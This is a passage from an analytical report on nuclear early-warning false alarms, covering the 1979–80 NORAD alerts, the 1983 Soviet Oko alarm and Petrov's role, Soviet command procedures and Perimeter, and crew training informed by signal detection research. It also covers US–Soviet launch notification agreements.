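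US officials disagreed about whether Brezhnev's message was sincere. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called it the start of a propaganda campaign and urged Brzezinski to send a sharp reply. As evidence, he pointed out that TASS, the Soviet news agency, had publicly taken the same position. He also noted that the message came before NATO's December decision on whether to deploy new US missiles in Europe.

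Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought it unwise to look for hidden political motives behind Brezhnev's concern. In a memorandum held at the National Security Archive, he asked whether Americans would also be concerned if they learned of a similar Soviet false alert that scrambled a dozen planes. He called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and proposed telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable and that the safeguards had worked. Odom reported that Shulman saw no reason to burden communications with another protest, and Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" beside this.

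Vance approved the sharply worded version of the US reply by accident, so a State Department official gave it to the Soviet embassy anyway on 4 December. In it, the US government called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control, but did not respond to his point about errors. The Soviet government replied later that month that it had not been looking for a polemic and that its concern was "profound and natural".

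Shulman had the better argument. The TASS commentary shows that Moscow wanted to use the incident, but a genuinely worried government would have had the same reason to publicise it. Brezhnev had also already raised this kind of worry in private. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, he objected to plans for very large US exercises simulating nuclear war, in which strategic bombers would take off towards the Soviet Union. He accepted that every country may train its forces, but said that this went far beyond normal training. If an exercise announced in advance could alarm him, an unexplained alert might well alarm him too.

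### Could one alert set off another?

After the June alerts, TASS claimed that the world had been on the brink of nuclear war for several minutes, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'*. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether there could be a chain reaction, in which Soviet duty officers saw the US alert on their own warning systems and responded to it. An unnamed defence official would not rule this out, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The National Security Archive notes that Brown did not discuss the possibility in his explanations to Carter.

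A single false alarm can start a chain reaction of alerts. Suppose that both governments put the odds of an attack by the other at 1 in 1,000, and that each multiplies those odds by ten whenever the other raises its alert level. A false alarm leads the United States to start its bombers' engines, and Soviet officers now put the odds at 1 in 100. They alert their own forces, so US officers also move to 1 in 100. The bombers take off, and the Soviet estimate rises to 1 in 10. After three such rounds, each side thinks an attack by the other is as likely as not, although neither has planned one and no sensor has detected a missile.

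It is a mistake to count the other side's reaction to an alert as new evidence of an attack. US officers who know that their own bombers moved first should expect a Soviet alert, and so should learn little from it. In practice, they might not know who moved first. They would also be partly right to raise their estimate of the odds of an attack, because a frightened opponent is more likely to strike.

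There is no evidence that anything like this began in 1979 or 1980. Brezhnev's November message refers only to "reports", and the National Security Archive considers it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert before the newspapers described it on 11 November. A reaction to a newspaper story days later could not have intensified an alert that lasted minutes. Bombers running their engines on US airfields would also be much harder to notice from abroad than bombers in the air.

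Hart and Goldwater had good reason to call the June bomber alerts prudent and to deny that the United States had come close to nuclear war. SAC's authority was limited because, according to NZPA-Reuter, bombers needed a direct order from the president to fly past a "failsafe" line in the far north. GAO, however, wrote in 1981 that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", but it did not say how.

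Sagan objects, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that jumpier officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or serious political tension.

The missile test is the less likely coincidence. With 60 Soviet test launches a year at random times, a half-hour false alert would have about one chance in 300 of overlapping with one. The new rule would give little protection during an overlap, because the satellites would detect real launches and supply the direct data that SAC was supposed to wait for. SAC's officers would have to notice that the direct sensor data showed one or two missiles while the data from NORAD showed 2,000.

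A crisis can last for weeks, which gives a false warning much more time to occur. Two separate faults in NORAD's computers led to alerts in the seven months from November 1979. At that rate, a 30-day crisis would have about a one in four chance of including another. Those months were unusually bad, so the figure is probably too high for other years, but the danger was still substantial.

The senators' defence rested on the many steps that US leaders would still have to take before an attack, and left out what Soviet leaders might do in the meantime. That omission mattered little in June 1980 because, although relations were bad, there was no military confrontation and the bombers stayed on the ground. In a confrontation, SAC would have had stronger reasons to get them into the air, where Soviet officers could see them but could not tell whether they would turn back.

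## Soviet warning procedures and the false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union also had false alarms, but it planned to use warnings differently. US war plans included an option to fire before the first warhead landed, while for most of the Cold War Soviet planners expected to fire only afterwards. How dangerous the false alarm of September 1983 was depends largely on whether Soviet leaders would have kept to that plan.

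### How Oko watched the US missile fields

The Soviet Union put its first warning satellites, named Oko ("eye"), into full service in 1982. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, described their design in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

Each satellite flew a long, narrow orbit that took it from about 600 km above the Earth to about 39,700 km and back, twice a day. Its sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against dark space but not against the Earth's surface. The designers therefore chose orbits from which a satellite saw the US missile fields near the edge of the Earth's disc for about six hours a day. A missile launched from Montana would then come into view against dark space as it climbed. This required the satellite to be less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile.

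Weak sensors were only one reason for this arrangement. The satellites had to watch only for ICBMs fired from US territory, because planners did not think submarine-launched missiles alone seriously threatened Soviet strategic forces. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, also cost more to launch, and early Oko satellites lasted only about two years.

The grazing angle was also meant to keep out sunlight. Light reflected from near the ground had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared, before reaching the satellite. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests how this protection could have failed. High clouds lie above much of the absorbing air. They normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the clouds over a missile base in Montana and the satellite Cosmos 1382 could line up so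 that the clouds acted as mirrors. As different clouds caught the sun, the computer would have counted separate launches. The three researchers present this as a guess, and it depends on high clouds that they assume rather than document.

Watching around the clock required at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area at once in case direct sunlight or reflections blinded one of them. They apparently did not foresee that sunlight could also look like a launch. Forden and colleagues count nine satellites in orbit in September 1983, but Podvig's list of launches and failures shows only seven still working. If each watched for six hours a day, seven satellites would overlap for most of the day but not all of it, so Cosmos 1382 may have been watching alone.

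### From Serpukhov-15 to the leadership

The satellites sent their data to Serpukhov-15, a control centre about 70 km southwest of Moscow. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warnings went from there to the command post of the early-warning army, which also ran the radars, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. Some alarms apparently went all the way to the General Staff automatically, with the officers' assessments following later.

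If the General Staff accepted a warning, its duty officer would set up a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

In peacetime, the equipment that controlled Soviet missiles physically could not carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order. Because this command did not launch any missiles, they could send it on weaker evidence than a launch would need. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

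| Step | Who took it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Computers at Serpukhov-15 | A signal that the software classified as a launch |
| Assessment | The early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff | A judgment that the alarm was credible |
| Preliminary command | The political and military leadership | A warning accepted by the General Staff |
| Launch order | The leadership, or a reserve command post if the leadership was lost | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |

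In Podvig's account, a satellite warning could lead at most to a preliminary command, and only if senior officers believed it. Soviet leaders could also choose not to respond to a single missile, or even a single explosion, if they thought it was an accident. Podvig describes the procedure in general terms, so some details may date from after 1983.

Geography was one reason for waiting. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its territory, and Forden and colleagues estimate that its radars would give leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning. Satellites could extend that to about 30 minutes, but leaders who insisted on radar confirmation would still have only 15. Podvig therefore argues that the satellites added evidence without adding time to decide.

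Soviet planners also thought they could wait before retaliating, because US missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos, and only a small part of it needed to survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15% of mobile launchers would be left after an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was under way, but it still expected to wait for the first explosions.

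Other specialists are less sure that Soviet leaders would have waited. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general writing for the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015), lists launch on warning among the three kinds of Cold War strike. Bruce Blair expected Soviet leaders to retaliate if they heard that an attack had begun and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig himself wrote in 2002 that the warning system planned in 1972 was supposed to make launch on warning possible. In 2025 he still accepted that launch on warning was technically possible, though extremely risky.

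Podvig's account of the procedure is more detailed, and it draws on people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces. But frightened leaders who could launch early might not have followed the procedure.

### The night of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15 that night. He was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and regularly took 12-hour shifts at the centre, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Since 1981 the KGB's "main objective" had been to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. The phrase comes from a speech, published by the National Security Archive (2018), by the KGB's then chairman, Yuri Andropov, who was leading the country by September 1983.

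Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, for a total of five, and the alarm changed to "missile attack". The alarm went automatically to the early-warning army, and apparently on to the General Staff.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. They could also look at the satellite's picture, which showed no launch. Petrov told the army's command post that he judged the alarm false.

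Petrov later explained his reasons to the journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* (2009) contains what Podvig considers the best account of the night. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even at such a tense time, and expected a real one to involve far more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He had good reason to distrust it, since only seven of the first 13 Oko satellites had worked for more than 100 days.

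The picture bypassed the computer that had produced the error, as SAC's direct display of sensor data did, although it came from the same satellite. Soviet radar would have provided a fully independent check, but it could not have detected a real missile until the missile was about halfway to its target.

Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles was sensible, but it depended on the false count being low. If more clouds had reflected sunlight and the computer had counted 200 missiles, the same reasoning would have suggested a real attack. Petrov also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, while some Soviet leaders feared that NATO might attack under cover of an exercise that autumn.

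Accounts differ on what Stanislav Petrov's duty instructions required. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* gives the popular version, that he decided not to report the alarm. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, writes that his job was to alert his superiors. Forden and colleagues write that his centre's task was to validate a satellite warning before forwarding it.

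Petrov reported to his superiors that the computer was wrong. The popular version, in which he kept the alarm to himself, is probably false, because the computer had already forwarded it. He recalled the General Staff calling him for more information, which suggests how far the alarm had gone. Contradicting the computer took some courage, because Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data.

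### How much depended on Petrov

General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-defence forces, published an account of the alarm in 1993. According to Podvig's summary, a high-level commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. It found that the software had wrongly processed the satellite's signal in difficult lighting, which fits the theory about clouds. A semi-official history says the minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, though it dates the alarm to July.

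Petrov remembered the investigation differently. He believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat instead of admitting that the system had gone into service with flaws. Both accounts may be true. Investigators could have pressured Petrov first and blamed the software later, and a general who was responsible for the system had little reason to dwell on how they treated Petrov.

In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (2022), Podvig praises Petrov's decision but denies that it averted a nuclear war. Three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed the alarm, and Podvig was certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. In 2025 he called this only "likely", which is easier to defend.

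Earlier false alarms support him. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran his live computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. A simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, much as NORAD's test data reached the Pentagon the following year. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer mistook a US missile's path, meant for calibration, for a real attack. Nobody began the launch procedure in response to either alarm.

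Soviet officers were also prepared to ignore their machines. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about 30 missile force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, because the rest recognised the error. This scepticism was a safeguard, though it might have slowed the response to a genuine order.

None of these cases happened in a month as tense as September 1983, and seven minutes before impact is very late to cancel an alarm. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, senior officers would have had to overrule the crew that knew the satellites best in order to reject it. The leadership might then have sent the preliminary command, which would have removed a physical barrier to launching missiles but would not have launched any. Petrov stopped a false warning from gaining support as it moved up the chain of command, though he probably did not save the world alone.

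### What changed after the alarm

Writers often present several features of the Soviet system as lessons of 1983. The evidence that the alarm caused them is uneven.

| Change | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software corrections for sunlight | The commission blamed the software; Forden and colleagues report later changes to software and hardware | Probable, but without dates or details |
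| Several satellites watching the same area | The design already included this; the number of satellites rose from seven in 1983 to nine in 1987 | Coverage improved, but the idea was older |
| A geostationary satellite as a backup | The first working one went up in March 1984 | The addition is certain; the reason for it is not |
| Confirmation by radar | The 1972 plan already gave radar this role; two large new radars began work in 1984 and 1985, five years late | Radar improved, but there is no sign of a new rule |

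The geostationary satellite, positioned above the Atlantic, viewed the US missile fields at the same low angle as the other satellites but from a different direction, so a reflection was unlikely to cause a false detection on both it and one of the others. It also covered the fields all day, which ended the periods when only one satellite was in position.

Forden and colleagues considered this addition consistent with their explanation of the alarm, because it came only six months later. But the Soviet Union had planned it before the alarm. Podvig records that it registered seven geostationary positions with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and said the first four would be in use from 1982.

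However, those positions were for a second generation of satellites, and the one launched in 1984 was an ordinary Oko. The alarm may have persuaded the Soviet Union to stop waiting for the new model. Routine delays could also explain the decision, since the new model did not fly until 1991.

### Perimeter

A country that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating risks losing its leaders before they can order a launch. The Soviet Union dealt with this risk by adding reserve command posts and, in the mid-1980s, a system called Perimeter. Perimeter's missiles carried a launch order instead of a warhead and could transmit it to the silos, bypassing every command post in between.

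According to Podvig, a reserve post could issue the order only if the leadership had already sent the preliminary command. The post then had to establish that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Podvig reports that Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, never operated automatically. Someone had to assess the situation and decide whether to retaliate, although outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers at a reserve post had. Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered switching it on in a dangerous period and telling the adversary, to discourage an attack on the leadership, but according to Podvig the idea had too little support.

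The argument for Perimeter is that it reduced the pressure to launch on warning. Leaders who believed that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait when a warning was doubtful. They did not have to tell the United States about the system to gain this benefit. But the system could deter an attack on the leadership only if the United States knew about it, and the Soviet Union did not try to explain its command procedures to Washington.

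The objection to Perimeter is that it left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, cut off from everyone who might know more. The conditions they had to check were also less independent than they seem. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could have met two of them: a detected explosion and loss of contact with the leadership. The main protection against this common-cause failure would have been the absence of a preliminary command.

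Perimeter therefore made it safer to delay a launch order but more dangerous to give the preliminary command in response to a false warning. Perimeter was probably still better than launch on warning, provided that leaders gave the preliminary command very rarely.

Russia seems to have kept a system of this kind. *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) counts three Sirena-M missiles, in service since 2022, that carry a command-and-control module instead of a warhead. They are probably the current version of Perimeter's command missiles.

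### Russia's warning satellites in 2026

Oko declined after 1996, and a fire at Serpukhov-15 in May 2001 cut contact with all four satellites then in orbit. Russia had lost all its warning satellites by February 2015, according to Podvig's *Blog archive*. It launched the first Tundra, a new type of satellite, that November.

Tundra satellites can apparently detect a missile against the Earth's surface, so they do not need a grazing view. Russia planned a fleet of ten and had launched six by March 2025, when *Space segment of Russia's early-warning system* (2025) listed three as still working. In December, Podvig wrote in *The space segment of the Russian early-warning system* (2025) that perhaps only one still worked.

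Podvig partly withdrew this in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). He had looked for the regular small manoeuvres that kept Oko satellites in their exact orbits, and found that the Tundra satellites had stopped making them. But Tundra satellites can look straight down, so they have less need for an exact orbit. Other satellite observers, Jonathan McDowell and Scott Tilley, pointed out that four of the satellites were still close to their old stations. All four had also begun drifting west at the same time, around September 2025, which looked planned, and Tilley had picked up normal radio signals. Podvig found this fairly convincing but still suspected that the satellites were not quite healthy.

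His website's status page, *Early warning*, lists four satellites as possibly working in January 2026. Four would be enough to watch all likely launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take all ten. The radar network is in better condition, with working radars at 11 sites.

Russia's nuclear doctrine has moved closer to launch on warning. Since 2020 it has allowed the use of nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and in 2024 the government extended this to data on a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the wording is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, because the geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed. If Russian leaders do intend to act on such data, they will depend on satellites far more than the Soviet procedure did, and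 at most four of the planned ten are working.

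## Training crews against complacency and overreaction

After the third false warning in ten days, Harold Brown told President Carter in a Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". He had also taken steps to reinforce the "human safeguards", meaning the officers who had recognised the warnings as false. These two aims conflict, because an officer who has learned to distrust the screen may also distrust it during an attack.

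Wright quotes Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser, as saying of the November 1979 alert that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that people had grown too relaxed about handling them.

### Judgment and readiness to say "attack"

Signal detection theory describes an operator's performance with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator can tell a signal from noise. The criterion measures how much evidence the operator needs before saying "signal". Both come from the hit rate (the share of real signals reported) and the false-alarm rate (the share of noise reported as a signal):

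```
d'        = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)
criterion = -1/2 x [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]
```

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A positive criterion means the operator is reluctant to say "signal".

The same numbers can describe a machine. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, gave people an automated aid that marked possible mines in sonar images, and ran it at two settings with the same sensitivity. The last row of the table adds an imaginary aid with better sensitivity.

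| Aid | Mines missed, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 50 | Total errors | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting | 11 | 6 | 17 | about 2 | +0.20 |
| Ready setting | 5 | 12 | 17 | about 2 | −0.29 |
| Imaginary better aid | about 2 | 6 | about 8 | 3 | −0.33 |

Moving from the cautious setting to the ready one avoids six misses and adds six false alarms. Only the better aid reduces the total.

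Telling officers to be more sceptical or more alert changes only their criterion, while better evidence can raise d′. An officer who optimally combines two independent displays, each with a d′ of 2, achieves a d′ of about 2.8. With a neutral criterion, this cuts both kinds of error from about 16% to 8%. SAC's new instruction to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data was therefore a better remedy than a warning to be careful.

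### Crews that never see an attack

Half the images in the sonar experiment contained a mine, so 39 of the cautious aid's 45 alerts were correct. If only one image in 1,000 had contained a mine, the same aid would have been correct about once in 155 alerts.

None of the thousands of warning conferences in 1979 and early 1980 concerned a real attack on North America, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have been right every time.

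Duty on the live system shows officers how often harmless events set off alarms and how often they mistake one for an attack, but not how often they would recognise a real attack. Without that hit rate, nobody can calculate their d′, the measure of how well they distinguish attacks from false alarms. A crew that dismissed every alarm would look the same as one with excellent judgment.

Simulations can give crews the practice with attacks that they don't get on duty, though only for the kinds of attack that trainers think of. But if every simulation contains an attack, trainees can pass by reporting one every time, which teaches a bad habit. Trainers need to mix in computer faults, sensor errors and harmless launches, in proportions that trainees can't guess. Even then, attacks have to be more common in simulations than in real life, because at realistic odds a trainee would see only false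 alarms for a whole career.

### What false alarms do to operators

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is getting on with other work when it is silent. Brown worried about compliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms damage compliance and missed signals damage reliance.

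In one experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included such a failure. One group had no help, and another had a perfect alarm. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

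| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm given) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| True alarms that students accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students accepted | – | – | 35% | – |

False alarms did more harm. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students whose alarm was always right, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They did worse than students with no alarm. While the alarm was silent, they also tracked the target worse than the students with a perfect alarm, so false alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

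These results only partly support Brown's fear. The students rarely ignored a true alarm, but they responded late. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms even though they expected some alarms to be false, so distrust did not protect them from overreacting. The groups had only eight students each, and a second's delay at a gauge is weak evidence of how a colonel would respond to a warning of 2,000 missiles.

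Experienced people doing real work may behave differently. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 automatic warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, from five US control centres. Of these, 47% were false, close to the 44% for Dixon's third group. But controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones, and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

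The controllers were watching the aircraft themselves, so the alerts were a second source of information. Officers with direct sensor data are in a similar position. But about half of the controllers' alerts were true, which regularly reminded them that the system was worth heeding. Missile warning crews get no such reminders about attacks, so the lack of a problem among controllers is only mildly reassuring.

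How noticeable a mistake is may matter as much as whether it is a miss or a false alarm. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites an experiment in which misses and false alarms did similar damage to trust when both were easy to spot. A screen showing 2,020 missiles while the sensors show none is a very easy mistake to spot. However, in driving experiments described in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds.

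In the sonar experiment, people were steadier when they knew how often the aid gave false alarms. All 70 participants worked with the aid at both settings, but only one group knew the false-alarm rates. The uninformed group became readier to report a mine when the aid produced more false alarms. The extra alarms made them more likely to agree with the aid, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. The informed group's threshold for reporting a mine hardly moved, and that group trusted the aid more. However, neither setting helped much. People were right 84% of the time without the aid, once they had practised, and 81% or 82% with it.

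This suggests that crews should know how often their equipment makes errors and what kind, which requires the kind of records NORAD did not keep before June 1980.

Reducing false alarms can also make crews less watchful. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews research finding that operators are more likely to stop checking a highly reliable system. In one study it describes, people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but they still caught fewer than people working without the machine. NORAD's repairs were worth making, but they gave later crews less practice with computer faults and less reason to expect them.

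### What crews practise

Brown told Carter that bomber crews "frequently practiced" starting their engines within minutes of a warning. This made the step quick and orderly, but it trained crews only to respond to a warning. Officers in the command posts decided whether to believe it.

The US Space Force now handles the satellite side of this work. Its crews learn on a simulator called the Standardized Space Trainer. Sentinel Colorado's *Block 10 training chief goes from aircraft to spacecraft* describes how the simulator imitates the real operations floor and combines simulated data from several sites. In *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force profile (Ayre, 2026), missile warning officer Captain Olivia Lane says that instructors train and evaluate crews on the most difficult circumstances they could meet.

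Unlike the crews of 1980, these crews have also reported large attacks as they happened, though not on North America. Iran fired about 300 missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024 and about 200 ballistic missiles in October. Between the two attacks, the warning squadrons used data from the first to build new simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. Ayre credits Lane's team with cutting processing times by more than 38% in October.

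Reporting regional missile attacks gives crews useful experience of real missiles, but it may not prepare them well for nuclear warning, where there is less room for false reports. According to the U.S. Space Force (2022), the 2nd Space Warning Squadron in Colorado does both jobs. Crews praised for reporting a barrage quickly might apply the same low threshold to nuclear warnings. Neither article gives a rate of false reports, so crews may have become faster partly by checking less.

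The people who grade crews also need training. For missile launch crews, which are separate from warning crews, Air Force Global Strike Command (2024) lets only qualified evaluators, or trainees under close supervision, run the tests. Candidate evaluators must first pass an "Evaluator Objectivity Evaluation". Something similar would matter even more for warning crews, whose evaluators have to judge an officer's reasoning as well as the answer.

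### Can a checklist cover every case?

Hart and Goldwater thought the command posts had handled the false data of June 1980 well, but noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were false. They asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack while still looking for the source of the error. They also asked whether anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgment. Their report did not answer either question.

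The first worry was practical. NORAD apparently switched off its outgoing data on 3 June, so SAC would have depended on a telephone call to learn what the radars without a direct line to it had found. The officers at both ends were also busy with the fault.

No checklist can cover every combination of fault and attack. Ten possible faults and ten kinds of attack already make 100 pairs, without counting the order in which they occur. Checklists are still necessary, as the senators accepted, because people under great pressure forget things. But an officer has to know what is happening before he can follow the right checklist, and in June 1980 the officers did not know.

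Crews in 2024 also found that a barrage left no time to get through their usual reporting, which a major described to Air & Space Forces Magazine as "very script-driven". Before the second attack, they prepared and practised a shorter script so that they could send only the critical information to the people who needed it. This is much safer than letting each officer decide under fire what to skip.

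If a checklist can't cover every case, training has to include cases that fit no checklist. An instructor could start with an obvious computer fault and then add a real launch on the direct sensor display, or have the radar fail during an announced test. Some of the crew would need to keep watching the sensors while others traced the fault. Instructors could score crews on both the real attacks they detected and the false alarms they raised, which would expose a crew that had learned to call everything a fault. In October 1980 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was still studying the weaknesses of NORAD's displays and procedures, so the Air Force had at least begun to look at how officers used them.

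### When training itself fails

Realistic drills can cause false alarms. According to Radio World, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency supervisor who ran the drill behind the 2018 false alert held it at a shift change because responding properly would be hard then. That is sound training in principle, but the FCC, which regulates US communications, told the Senate that the drill's recorded message contradicted itself by including both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

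One officer believed the second phrase and sent a real alert to the public. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, attributes the mistake to a failure to hear or understand that this was an exercise. A misunderstanding between two supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision, and no second officer had to confirm the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two officers to validate an alert, according to MPR News (2018). A second officer protects against one person's mishearing, but might not help if both hear the same misleading recording.

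A second person checking a warning also helps only if that person speaks up. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter from the aircraft carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another. The crew was defending a ship, not running a national warning system, but it too had minutes to judge a possible threat. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given what he knew, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

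The U.S. Navy's summary also lists two causes that concern the team more than the captain. The cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of the carrier's group, and its crew gave too little "forceful backup", which means challenging a superior who seems about to make a mistake. Training each officer alone can't fix either problem. Missile warning also depends on several command posts, so a crew that has never practised with the other posts may not know whose doubts to take seriously.

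### Did Petrov's technical background matter?

Petrov was a software engineer who had worked on Oko's programs. An officer who had only learned to operate the console might have trusted the system more. One could take this as a reason to put engineers on watch at warning centres.

But some of Petrov's reasons for doubting the warning, such as the small number of missiles, required no engineering knowledge, and the American duty officers had recognised their false warnings mostly by comparing displays.

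One correct decision is also weak evidence of ability. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that engineers would reject such an alarm 90% of the time and other officers 70%, or that both groups would reject it 70% of the time. Petrov's decision should raise their confidence in the first possibility only from 50% to about 56%. And people remember his case because it turned out well.

In signal detection terms, Petrov could have rejected the false alarm because he was good at telling attacks from faults (a high d′) or because he required very strong evidence before reporting any attack (a high criterion). Knowing the system's flaws could have had either effect. To find out which, someone would have had to test engineers and ordinary officers on the same mixture of simulated attacks and simulated faults. If the engineers rejected more of the faults but also more of the attacks, their background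 would have made them more sceptical without making them better at telling the two apart.

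## US–Soviet and US–Russian exchange of warning information

The safeguards described so far worked within one country, but a government that launches a missile usually knows more about it than officers watching from abroad. It can announce a test beforehand or explain quickly when something goes wrong. Two governments can also share data from their warning sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange launch notices and explanations in the 1970s and 1980s, but a permanent exchange of sensor data never began.

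| Arrangement | What a government sends | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | Notice of some missile launches; reports of nuclear accidents and of unexplained objects on its warning systems | Before a launch, or at once after an incident | The other government, by hotline if urgent |
| Secret protocol, 1976 | One of six code messages about an incident | At once | The other end of the hotline |
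| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Notices that other agreements require, and voluntary messages | As those agreements require | The other country's centre |
| Launch notification agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of every ICBM or SLBM launch | At least 24 hours before | The other country's centre |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 (never opened) | Launches that its own warning system has detected | As events unfold | Officers of both countries, in Moscow |

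### Advance notice of launches

The 1971 agreement required a government to announce a launch only if the missile would fly beyond its own territory towards the other country. It probably did not cover the Soviet missiles that led to the threat assessment conference of 15 March 1980, because they came down on Soviet territory in Kamchatka. The SALT II arms treaty of 1979 would have required notice of more launches, but it too exempted tests within national territory, and it never entered into force. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two governments widened the 1971 requirement.

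A separate 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required each navy to warn ships and aircraft three to five days before doing anything dangerous on or over the high seas. These notices gave the area to avoid but not the reason, so a missile warning officer could not tell from them whether to expect a missile or gunnery practice.

The 1988 agreement covered every ICBM and SLBM launch, in any direction. Its text, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988), requires coordinates for the area where the warheads should land. With such a notice in March 1980, US officers would have known to expect missiles in Kamchatka while NORAD's computers still showed Alaska as a possible target.

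The notices are less precise about timing. Each is valid for four days from the planned date, and the sender does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within that period. At the Soviet rate of 50 to 60 test launches a year, at least one notice would be open up to about 45% of the time, assuming that launches came at random times and each had its own notice. An officer who sees a launch therefore can't dismiss it just because a notice is open. The missile also has to come from the announced area and head for the announced target. For a submarine launch, the announced area can be a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean.

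Both governments send these notices through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began work in April 1988. The US centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, according to *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, by the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The centres exchanged faxes by satellite, in English from Washington and in Russian from Moscow, and encrypted them with random data on floppy disks.

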